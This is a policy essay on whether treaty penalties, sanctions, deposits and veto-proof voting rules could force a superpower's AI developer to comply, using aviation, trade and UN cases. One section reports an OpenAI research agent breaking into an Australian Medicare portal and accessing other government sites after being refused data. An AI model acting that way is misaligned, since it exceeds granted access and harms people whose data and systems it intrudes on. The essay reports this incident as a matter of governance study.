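On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. The next day, China's aviation regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the model, and on 12 March the European Union suspended its flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding it. On 13 March the FAA grounded the model, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

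American airlines could not carry passengers on the Boeing 737 MAX again until the FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020. European regulators did their own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Boeing replaced its chief executive, halted production of the aircraft for several months and lost about $20 billion.

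Foreign regulators isolated the FAA within three days by using their control over their own airspace and airlines. They did not need power over Boeing's factories. The US government did not retaliate, although Boeing is one of the largest American exporters.

The case was unusually easy in two respects. The danger was visible and affected American passengers as much as anyone else, so the US government had its own reasons to act. A dispute over a laboratory's safety tests might involve no accident to investigate. The US government also acted so quickly that nobody learned what would have happened if it had defended the aircraft for months.

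No international body imposed the penalty either. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards, and countries may refuse aircraft from places that do not meet them. Trager and colleagues describe the decision to stop flights as bilateral, and say the ICAO may investigate and propose improvements but does not enforce. For example, Britain decided by itself to stop flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh after a Russian airliner crashed in Egypt in 2015. Aviation is one of the main models for the proposed AI organization, and in aviation too, national regulators hold the power to enforce.

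### ZTE and Huawei

The United States has hurt two Chinese champions much more severely. ZTE, a maker of telecommunications equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally sent American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had also lied about disciplining the employees involved, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and on 9 May, less than four weeks later, it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

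Beijing could not quickly replace the missing parts, but Xi could ask Trump for help. On 13 May Trump wrote that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business because too many jobs in China had been lost. He soon linked the matter to the trade deal he was negotiating with China and pointed out that ZTE bought many parts from American companies. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July.

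So ZTE was penalized for its violation, and it accepted conditions that its government was unlikely to impose. But a ban meant to last seven years ended after three months because the president of the enforcing country wanted something else from China. A company that expects its government to make such a deal has less reason to fear even a penalty that could destroy it.

Huawei got no such settlement. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company, then the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on a list of foreign firms that Americans may not supply without an export license. Huawei had stockpiled parts and could still buy from non-American companies. Washington closed much of that second route in 2020 by extending its rules to chips made abroad with American technology. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC then stopped supplying Huawei.

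Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020. Partly because of the sale, Huawei's revenue fell almost 29 percent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan. It also became a leading supplier of Chinese AI chips.

The restrictions did lasting damage to Huawei's phone business outside China, and its revenue might have grown much more without them. But the company survived, and the restrictions gave Chinese customers and the Chinese state a strong reason to pay for substitutes. Much of the loss L from outcasting can therefore be temporary if the target has a large home market and time to develop its own supplies.

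Both cases also show how one country can enlist others in penalizing a company. A Taiwanese factory followed American rules because it needed American tools. An international organization without such technology could not have threatened to withhold it.

### European fines and American threats

The European Union has less control over technology than the United States, but few large companies want to lose its market. In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own advertising services. In December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, another platform law.

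Washington treated the fines as attacks on American companies. In August 2025 Trump had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules or taxes discriminated against American firms. After the Google fine he threatened a trade investigation. Later in December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

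Apple appealed its fine but also changed its App Store terms in Europe, where it risked further penalties. This is the strongest point in favor of this view, because the company had its own interests and adjusted to a foreign rule while its government was denouncing that rule.

Still, the fines on Apple and Meta came to less than 0.2 percent of each company's annual revenue, although the law allows up to 10 percent. The fines may have been small because of American pressure, but also because the law was new and the breaches were short. Trump's warning over Google did not stop the Commission from fining X three months later.

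The Commission also fines Chinese companies. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over dangerous products, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU warns Temu of hefty fine as banned products keep appearing*. The Commission later warned that Temu could be fined again because its controls were still inadequate. Paying such a fine may be cheaper for a company than changing how it does business.

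### The Commission's new powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

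On 1 September the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, calls these requests the first enforcement actions under the new powers. By early December there was no public report of a fine or market restriction under those powers.

Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is afraid to use its powers. It took almost two years to fine X after opening its case against the company. American visa bans have evidently not stopped it from questioning American companies. On 2 December, an EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times'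 *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But a request for information is only a small burden on a company. The Commission's willingness to use its powers will be clearer when it has to decide whether to take a popular American model off the European market.

Even that penalty would not stop a training run in the United States. The company would lose its European customers for the model but keep its data centers, its engineers and the model. It might accept the loss if it expected a decisive technical lead, or if the US government offered to replace those sales with its own purchases.

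### What Australia could do about OpenAI

The breach of the Australian health data portal shows how little a smaller country may be able to do. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public files. The date comes from documents that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes in detail.

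OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public, and staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly rebuked OpenAI and said an inquiry would examine whether it could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). A parliamentary committee held a hearing on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologized, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on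 breaches* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

No charges followed. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the agent broke no current Australian law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has therefore examined whether existing law would have allowed a prosecution. Australia also had no rule requiring OpenAI to report the breach.

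In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require companies to report such incidents and create a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It is also considering a new crime of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties. This makes sense when the regulator may have no other way to learn of a breach, but it also reduces the penalty for the breach itself.

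Australia could have gone further, for example by banning OpenAI's products from government offices, but Albanese called the breach minor and his government wants American AI companies to invest in the country. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Australia would do after a serious disaster. It is better evidence that a country needs suitable laws before an incident, since OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that reporting had been voluntary.

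The agent was also running on a model that OpenAI had not released, so an import bar on a dangerous product would not have applied. To punish the company, Australia would have had to restrict OpenAI's other products, which many Australians use and which were not involved.

### Who had the power to punish

When a champion suffered badly, the pressure came from governments that controlled a large market or a scarce technology. China and Europe together account for a large part of Boeing's customers, and the United States controlled chips and software that ZTE and Huawei needed. None of these governments needed an international body's permission. These cases show that a superpower's champion can be punished, but they do not show that an international AI organization could do it.

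The European Commission could be considered an international precedent, since it acts for 27 countries and fines companies whose home governments never agreed to its rules. But the Commission has a single market, with courts and national authorities that carry out its decisions. No planned AI organization would have this, so each penalty would have to rely on member countries' own markets.

The regime could add coordination. Suppose a hypothetical developer earns 60 percent of its revenue at home, 20 percent in the EU and 1 percent in each of 20 smaller countries, and would lose 10 percent of its revenue by obeying a rule. The EU could make it comply by threatening to close its market, because losing that market would cost the developer more than obeying. None of the smaller countries could do so alone, but all 20 together could. If one of them kept buying, the other 19 would still be enough,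 so each would be tempted to let the rest enforce the rule. The requirement to write trade bars into national law is meant to remove that temptation.

A common finding would also help countries defend the penalties under WTO rules. Governments may restrict trade to protect safety or essential security, but they may not use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industries. Trager and colleagues argue that the trade bars they propose would fit these rules, which rely heavily on international standards to tell honest safety measures from protectionism. Twenty small countries acting on a shared standard would also be harder to accuse of protectionism than a rival superpower.

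The home government could still undo the penalty's effect. If it replaced half of the 20 percent that the developer lost abroad, the penalty would cost the company no more than compliance. Twenty countries would also have to give up a leading developer's models while their competitors elsewhere kept using them. Australia had a grievance of its own but was still trying to attract OpenAI's investment.

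## The view that penalties fixed in advance could bind a superpower

Countries in Australia's position hesitate because they have to decide on a penalty when they already face a powerful company and its government. Members of a treaty could instead agree on the penalty at the start, when nobody knows whose company will break the rules, and write the procedure so that the penalty applies unless they act to stop it. A superpower that accepted such a clause could not later veto its use.

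### Keeping the accused out of the vote

The UN Charter already has a rule of this kind. Article 27(3), which gives the Security Council's five permanent members their veto, also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes.

According to *In Hindsight* (2014), from Security Council Report, a research organization that follows the Council, the duty to abstain applies only to substantive rather than procedural decisions, and only when the member is a party to a dispute. The Council must also be acting under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under a similar provision on regional bodies. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council imposes binding sanctions, so a permanent member could veto sanctions against itself even if every member obeyed the rule.

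Few Security Council members have obeyed the abstention rule in Article 27(3). By 2014 only six had ever abstained on this ground, most recently Argentina in June 1960. Britain and France are the only permanent members among the six, and neither has done so since 1947. On 15 March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared the next day's referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft called for a peaceful resolution of "this dispute", which placed it under Chapter VI, but no Council member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain, according to *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017). Seven months later, Australia and Ukraine called for the rule to be revived.

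Some scholars think the obligatory abstention rule has lapsed through disuse. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, argues that it is still valid and that the Council could identify the parties to a dispute from the text of a draft resolution. The Charter does not define a dispute or name anyone to decide whether one exists, so a permanent member can always claim the matter is only a "situation".

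An AI treaty could avoid these gaps by barring the accused from votes on penalties as well as findings, and by defining the accused as the country that hosts the developer named in the complaint. But this rule would work only if the council had enough other members. In the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the United States and China would at first be the only two members. If the accused had to abstain, its rival would judge the case alone, and neither government is likely to accept that.

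### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

The WTO uses a different device, called reverse or negative consensus. Countries could block rulings under GATT, but a WTO panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, votes to reject it. The same rule covers permission to retaliate against a loser that does not comply. The United States joined the WTO on these terms and has lost many disputes there, so at least one superpower has accepted rulings it could not block.

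The United States found another way to block World Trade Organization rulings. A losing country may appeal before the members adopt a ruling, and the ruling then has no effect until the appeal ends. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, is supposed to have seven judges, but appointing them requires an ordinary consensus, so a single member can block appointments. The first Trump administration did so until too few judges were left to hear cases, and the Biden administration did not reverse the policy, as Howse recounts in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. According to the European Union's *EU STATEMENTS MADE AT THE REGULAR DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING* (2026), guaranteed access to binding two-stage dispute settlement was lost on 11 December 2019.

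All seven seats on the WTO's Appellate Body are now empty. On 23 June 2026 the United States blocked a request from 130 members to fill them, for the 98th time, according to *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026). The United States says the WTO has not addressed its "fundamental concerns" about dispute settlement (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

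These concerns may be sincere, but the blockade also protects the United States when it loses a case. On 24 February 2026 the United States refused the appointments for the 95th time. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that at the same meeting the United States appealed a ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act to the Appellate Body, which it was keeping empty. The ruling, in a case brought by China, cannot take effect while the appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has no members to hear it.

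The United States did all this without leaving the WTO or changing the rule on reverse consensus. It used a vote that the designers had left under the ordinary consensus rule. A more careful text would have closed this route by keeping judges in office until their successors arrived, or by making the panel's ruling final whenever no appeals court could sit. A superpower could still withhold its budget contribution or ignore the ruling, but it would have to break a rule openly.

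### Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

In July 2015 the Security Council unanimously endorsed a deal under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Council's Resolution 2231 contained a mechanism, known as snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

Sievers and Daws (2020) explain in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* how sanctions could return under the Iran nuclear deal. Any country in the deal could notify the UN Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If no such resolution passed, the old sanctions came back at midnight after the thirtieth day.

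Normally, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have vetoed a proposal to restore sanctions on Iran. Under Resolution 2231, the Council voted instead on whether to continue sanctions relief, so one permanent member's veto could end the relief. By agreeing to this in advance, Russia and China gave up their power to protect Iran ten years before the sanctions returned.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favor (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It failed for lack of votes, so no country needed to veto it. Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months,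 which also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, forbid arms deals with Iran and penalize work on its ballistic missiles, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*.

The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* calls snapback a mechanism that "cannot be blocked". It produced a decision as designed, but Russia and China then refused to recognize the result. They argue that the three European countries had no right to trigger the mechanism, and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Both said they would keep trading with Iran, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. VOA reports that the US government accuses Russia of supplying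 Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of one of the restored resolutions.

Russia and China have also kept the UN from monitoring the sanctions. The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus and can do little, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council could not agree on a chair for the committee. In April Russia and China apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, and they rejected the experts whom UN staff had proposed for a monitoring panel. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

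Britain insists that the sanctions on Iran still bind every UN member, and UN staff treat them as back in force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. In practice, the sanctions restrict Iran's dealings with the countries that apply them. France, Germany, Britain and the United States might form a monitoring team outside the UN, as countries did for North Korea after Russia ended the UN's monitoring in 2024.

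Part of the trouble was the deal's wording. By January 2020 officials already disagreed about whether it let the United States, which had left in 2018, trigger the mechanism. When Washington tried that August, most Council members rejected the attempt because the United States was no longer in the deal. China also argued in 2025 that the American withdrawal had caused Iran's violations. An AI treaty could state more clearly who may complain and what evidence they need, which would weaken such legal objections. But Russia and China also had good political reasons to keep trading with a partner, and clearer wording would not have removed those.

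In 2015, Russia and China accepted that a penalty might fall on Iran, which is much easier than accepting one that might fall on themselves.

### A deposit that the violator loses

Each superpower could deposit money with a custodian when it joined an AI regime, and lose the money if it broke the rules. Builders often put up a similar bond, which the customer can claim if the builder abandons the work. None of the arms treaties discussed above used such a deposit, so there is no comparable record to judge it by.

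Let K be the size of the deposit and f the chance that a violation leads to its loss. This chance covers detecting the breach, making the finding and actually taking the money. If the deposit is the only penalty, the superpower complies when

f × K > G, or K > G/f

where G is again the gain from defiance. In the invented example used throughout, the superpower gained 50. If it was certain to lose the deposit after a violation, anything above 50 would be enough. At an 80 percent chance the deposit must exceed 62.5, and at 50 percent it must exceed 100. In money, a government that valued its champion's lead at $400 billion would have to deposit more than $500 billion at an 80 percent chance of forfeiture.

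The superpower can lose the deposit only once, so the deposit must cover the whole future gain from defiance. If defiance brings 10 every year, starting now, and the government values each year's gain at 90 percent of the previous year's, the total gain is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If the chance of losing the deposit is still 80 percent, the deposit must exceed 125.

An honest member would pay much less than these figures, since the deposit could earn interest for its owner. The main cost would be the risk of losing the deposit through a false finding. If that risk were 2 percent a year, a deposit of 62.5 would cost the member an average of 1.25 a year.

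The deposit also helps the enforcers, because they would give up no exports by taking it. Against the superpower in the earlier example, they would still expect to lose 36 through retaliation and gain only 30 from upholding the rule, so they would hold back if they had to vote. If they shared 10 units of the forfeited money, their gain would rise to 40 and they would act. But that would also reward false accusations, especially if the rival superpower received a share. Paying the money into a fund for safety research would remove the incentive to accuse falsely, but also the extra incentive to act.

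Custody is harder to arrange. A government can refuse to hand over money that it holds itself, and Washington can obstruct many dollar payments even when the money is abroad. The custodian would have to be a smaller country that both superpowers trusted, and it would face their threats in any dispute. But keeping money it already held would be easier than organizing an embargo.

The superpower could also withdraw from the treaty and ask for its deposit back. If it lost the deposit by leaving, the deposit would add to V, the cost of exit that limits every penalty. In the earlier example, a deposit of 62.5 would raise V from 45 to 107.5. But lawful withdrawal would then cost as much as cheating. Finke expects governments to prefer AI agreements with a plausible way out and thinks an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty is more likely to be violated. If the custodian instead returned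 the money after a lawful exit, the deposit would deter secret violations by members but would not stop a superpower from giving notice and then building what it liked.

### Who carries out an automatic penalty

All four devices make it harder for a superpower to stop a penalty by voting against it. They don't make other states carry the penalty out. In the compliance inequality, p is the chance of a lasting penalty, and it has two parts:

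p = d × e

where d is the chance that the members decide on the penalty and e is the chance that they then carry it out and keep it up. In 2025 snapback raised d almost to 1, but e depended on governments that had not changed their minds about Iran. In the earlier example the superpower complied only if p was above about 0.83. Even with a certain decision, e alone would have to be that high.

A deposit could make up part of the difference. Suppose d is 1 but e is only 0.5. The expected loss from the penalty of 60 is then 30, which leaves 20 of the superpower's gain uncovered. A deposit above 25, with an 80 percent chance of forfeiture, would cover the rest. Without the penalty, the deposit would have to be much larger.

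Governments can also raise e in advance by writing trade bans into national law, as the proposal for certifying countries would require. Hardware could go further. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that would automatically shut down large clusters above an agreed limit, though they accept that such hardware is not ready.

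The bodies that judge and monitor compliance need the same protection from obstruction as the penalty itself. Reverse consensus covered WTO rulings but not the appointment of judges, and snapback covered the sanctions but not the experts who were to monitor them. A treaty could give inspectors a mandate that lasts until members vote to end it, fill vacancies automatically from a list agreed at the start, and fund the staff several years ahead. Each clause removes one way to obstruct the penalty, but drafters are unlikely to foresee every way, and a superpower can afford lawyers to look for the ones they missed.

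### Why a superpower would sign

A government that expected to be the target would gain nothing from a clause fixing penalties in advance. The best reason to sign is that the clause would also bind its rival. Washington might accept penalties it could not veto if Beijing had to accept them on the same terms.

Suppose a superpower's government expects that either it or its rival will someday want to break the rules, but does not know which. A clause that works would spare the government a harm of 80 if the rival is the one, and would make it forgo the gain of 50 if it is the one itself. At even odds, signing is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 50 = 15, so it signs. It would refuse if it put its chance of being the one held back above about 62 percent.

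It would also refuse if it expected the clause to bind the rival less firmly. If an American government thought the penalty would always work against the United States but only half the time against China, signing would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 50 = −5. People who believe that treaties bind democracies more than dictatorships would expect a gap like this. Evidence that the penalty would work equally well against both countries may therefore matter more to Washington than the size of the penalty.

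The history of the veto offers some support for the idea that governments accept limits to constrain a rival. In April 2022 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the resolution. Security Council Report (2026) suggests that they may have wanted to draw attention to Russia, which had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and vetoed a resolution about it.

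A debate does a permanent member little harm, however, and the superpowers have resisted anything stronger. In 2005 pressure from China, Russia and the United States reportedly kept language on veto restraint out of a UN summit declaration. Two voluntary pledges of restraint in cases of mass atrocity each have the support of more than 100 countries, but neither the United States nor China has joined. The permanent members have also shown almost no interest in using the abstention rule against one another, apparently because they would rather keep their own freedom than limit a rival's.

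WTO membership is the better precedent, because the United States and China both accepted reverse consensus there and each could use it against the other. The American blockade began only after years of experience had shown Washington which rulings it disliked. The parties to an AI agreement might learn much sooner which of them its penalties would restrict. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. As long as Washington expects American laboratories to reach any agreed limit first, it will probably see an automatic penalty mainly as a restriction on the United States.

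## Whether a superpower can absorb a penalty or deter it by retaliation

Even if nobody can veto a penalty, it works only if it hurts the superpower more than defiance benefits it and the enforcing countries are willing to bear the retaliation. The invented example assumed figures for these losses. Real figures are scarce, but governments have imposed economic sanctions hundreds of times since the First World War, and researchers have tried to count how often the target gave way.

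### How often sanctions work

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 sanctions episodes and judged about a third of them successful. Their 1990 edition found almost the same rate, with 40 successes in 115 cases. They score each case from 1 to 4 on how fully the target met the demand and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiply the two scores. A product of 9 or more counts as a success, which requires at least 3 on both scores but does not require the target to have met the demand in full. Hufbauer accepts in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, that others may judge success differently.

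In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) accepted only five of the 40 successes in the 1990 edition, or about 4 percent of all the cases. Pape concluded that direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the others, found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession, and classified six as not economic sanctions and three as indeterminate. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who had worked on the original study, responded in the same journal, and Pape stood by the recount in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

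Of the cases that Pape rejected as successes for sanctions, just over half (18) involved force. Crediting sanctions with all 18 would raise the success rate from 4 to 20 percent. Pape's stricter count is probably the better guide for an AI regime, since most proposals give the regime no army to use if sanctions fall short.

Pape counts only attempts to change a country's political behavior, not trade disputes, in which a government wants better terms of trade. An order to stop a training run looks more like an attempt to change political behavior. Pape gives several reasons why such attempts fail: people will endure a lot rather than give in to foreigners, modern governments find substitutes for what they can no longer buy, and unpopular rulers shift the losses onto their opponents. None of this requires being a superpower, so if Pape is right, economic penalties would often fail against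 weaker members too, at least those that depend on the enforcers less heavily than South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States.

Newer data have not settled the dispute. The Global Sanctions Data Base has grown from 729 cases, covering 1950 to 2016, in VoxEU's *The Global Sanctions Data Base* to 1,547 in *The Global Sanctions Data Base Release 4*. According to The New York Times (2022), its compilers found that sanctions completely achieved about 35 percent of their stated goals and at least partly achieved about half, though two of them cautioned that such coding is subjective. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) cites earlier work on the same database that found a success rate of about 30 percent. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reports an academic consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change in about 40 percent of cases. None of these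 figures is close to Pape's, and they differ from one another partly because some include partial successes.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

Most of these rates leave out threats that worked, which is the same selection effect Miller described for nuclear programs. When a target gives in early, both sides avoid losing trade, so threats should succeed more often than imposed sanctions. Only five of the 116 cases Drezner counts in the 1990 data ended at the threat stage.

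Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for sanctions threats that were never carried out in disputes over trade barriers, labor standards and environmental rules. American law sets out formal procedures for sanctions in these disputes, so the threats are on record. The United States never imposed the sanctions in 135 of the 195 cases, and the target made significant concessions in 66.7 percent of those 135. The rate was 41.7 percent in the 60 cases where it did impose sanctions. The difference was largest for labor standards, where 15 of 26 threats worked but none of the seven sanctions did.

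Demands that a country change its regulations resemble license terms more than the wars and coups in the older data do, so these figures are encouraging for a regime. Drezner also disputes Pape's division between trade disputes and politics, since telling a country to rewrite its domestic laws is a political demand. But the United States made every one of these threats, so the results are little evidence of what other countries can do to a superpower.

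Drezner mentions in a footnote that the bias could also run the other way, because governments may never make threats they expect to fail. This matters particularly for superpowers. If other countries rarely threaten them, the data leave out threats that would have failed, and the success rate comes mostly from easier targets.

An earlier model by Drezner gives another reason for doubt. It predicts that two countries may prefer a long deadlock to a deal that would otherwise suit both when they expect many future conflicts and the issue is hard to divide. Each worries that any concession now will weaken it later. A dispute between the United States and China over a frontier training run could easily meet both conditions.

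### Large targets in the data

The datasets contain few cases where the target's economy was about as large as the sender's, so there is no reliable success rate for sanctions against superpowers. Differences in success by size of demand give some indirect evidence. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in about half the cases with a modest demand, but in only about a fifth of those meant to stop a military campaign.

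The Soviet Union is the clearest older example of a superpower under sanctions. In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter stopped most American grain sales to the Soviet Union because it had invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet government bought grain from Argentina and other suppliers instead, American farmers protested, and President Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

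Drezner cites a success from 1990, when the first Bush administration made a trade agreement conditional on Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to intervene militarily in Lithuania. The Soviet economy was in deep trouble, and Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. But Soviet troops attacked the television tower in Vilnius in January 1991 and killed 14 people, so the threat may only have delayed the use of force.

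A bigger coalition does not reliably make sanctions more successful. Drezner (2000) reports in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that repeated statistical tests found either no relationship or a negative one between cooperation among the sanctioning countries and success. This may be partly because governments seek allies for the hardest cases. Informal coalitions also tend to weaken as members quietly resume trade. An AI organization could perhaps prevent that by monitoring members, but it would have to criticize its own members.

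### Russia since 2022

Russia's economy is about a tenth the size of China's, but the country has nuclear weapons, a Security Council veto and exports that other countries need. The sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 are the most economic pressure a modern coalition has put on a great power. Within weeks of the invasion, the G7 countries and the European Union froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut several large banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system, and banned exports of advanced chips and aircraft parts. Europe later stopped most imports of Russian oil by sea.

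In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by less than 2 percent, then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on the war. Growth slowed sharply in 2025. Russia lost most of its European gas market and had to sell its oil at a discount, much of it to China and India. *The Global Sanctions Data Base Release 4* estimates that sanctions had a relatively small average effect on Russia's trade with the countries imposing them, though the reductions varied widely.

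Russia did not withdraw. In September 2022 it declared the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, and it was still fighting when the sanctions entered their fourth year.

The threat of sanctions may have failed because Russia did not believe it, which would mean that p in the compliance inequality looked small to Moscow. President Joe Biden had warned of severe consequences before the invasion, but the response to the annexation of Crimea in 2014 had been mild, and few people expected the West to freeze the reserves. But this explains only the decision to invade, because Russia's leaders still preferred to continue once they knew how heavy the sanctions were. The frozen reserves also gave them little reason to stop unless they expected to get the money back, and a forfeited deposit would have the same weakness.

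Defenders of the sanctions can argue that they made it harder for Russia to build weapons. Pape would call this economic warfare, since it reduces what the target can do whether or not the target changes its mind. Similarly, an AI regime that kept chips away from a champion might delay a dangerous system even if the host government never accepted the ruling.

### The exchange over chips and rare earths

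The American chip controls on China work mainly by denying it particular goods that would improve its military capabilities. Pape has a separate term for this, strategic embargo.

China's first responses to the American chip export controls of October 2022 were mild. It complained to the World Trade Organization that December. In 2023 it barred the American memory-chip maker Micron from critical infrastructure projects and began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium. It did not ban sales of these metals to the United States until December 2024, after Washington had tightened the chip controls again.

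The exchange escalated sharply in April 2025, when Trump announced tariffs on most of the world and China imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers use in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. At the peak, American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. A shortage of magnets made Ford stop production at a Chicago plant for about a week. In May the two governments agreed to cut most of the new tariffs.

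At the end of September, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. This Affiliates Rule covered many Chinese subsidiaries that had not been on the earlier lists. On 9 October, China announced far broader rare-earth controls that would apply worldwide, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, before the end of the month.

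The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the American account of the deal. China would suspend the October controls and the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March, drop its investigations of American chip companies, and buy at least 25 million tons of soybeans in each of the next three years. It would also issue general licenses for rare earths and several other minerals. The United States would take 10 percentage points off its tariffs and suspend both the Affiliates Rule and its measures against Chinese shipping for a year. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the suspension of the Affiliates Rule as a concession in return for China's delay of the October controls.

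China made more concessions, but most of them withdrew measures it had adopted in retaliation. Washington gave up a rule that was barely a month old and kept its main chip controls. The White House claimed that the general licenses would in effect remove the controls China had imposed since 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA a year later that general licensing requirements remained. In September 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to CBS News.

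Chinese retaliation stopped the latest American escalation but did not reverse the original controls. This suggests that if a regime penalized a Chinese champion, a narrow penalty might survive retaliation, but a rapidly widening one would not.

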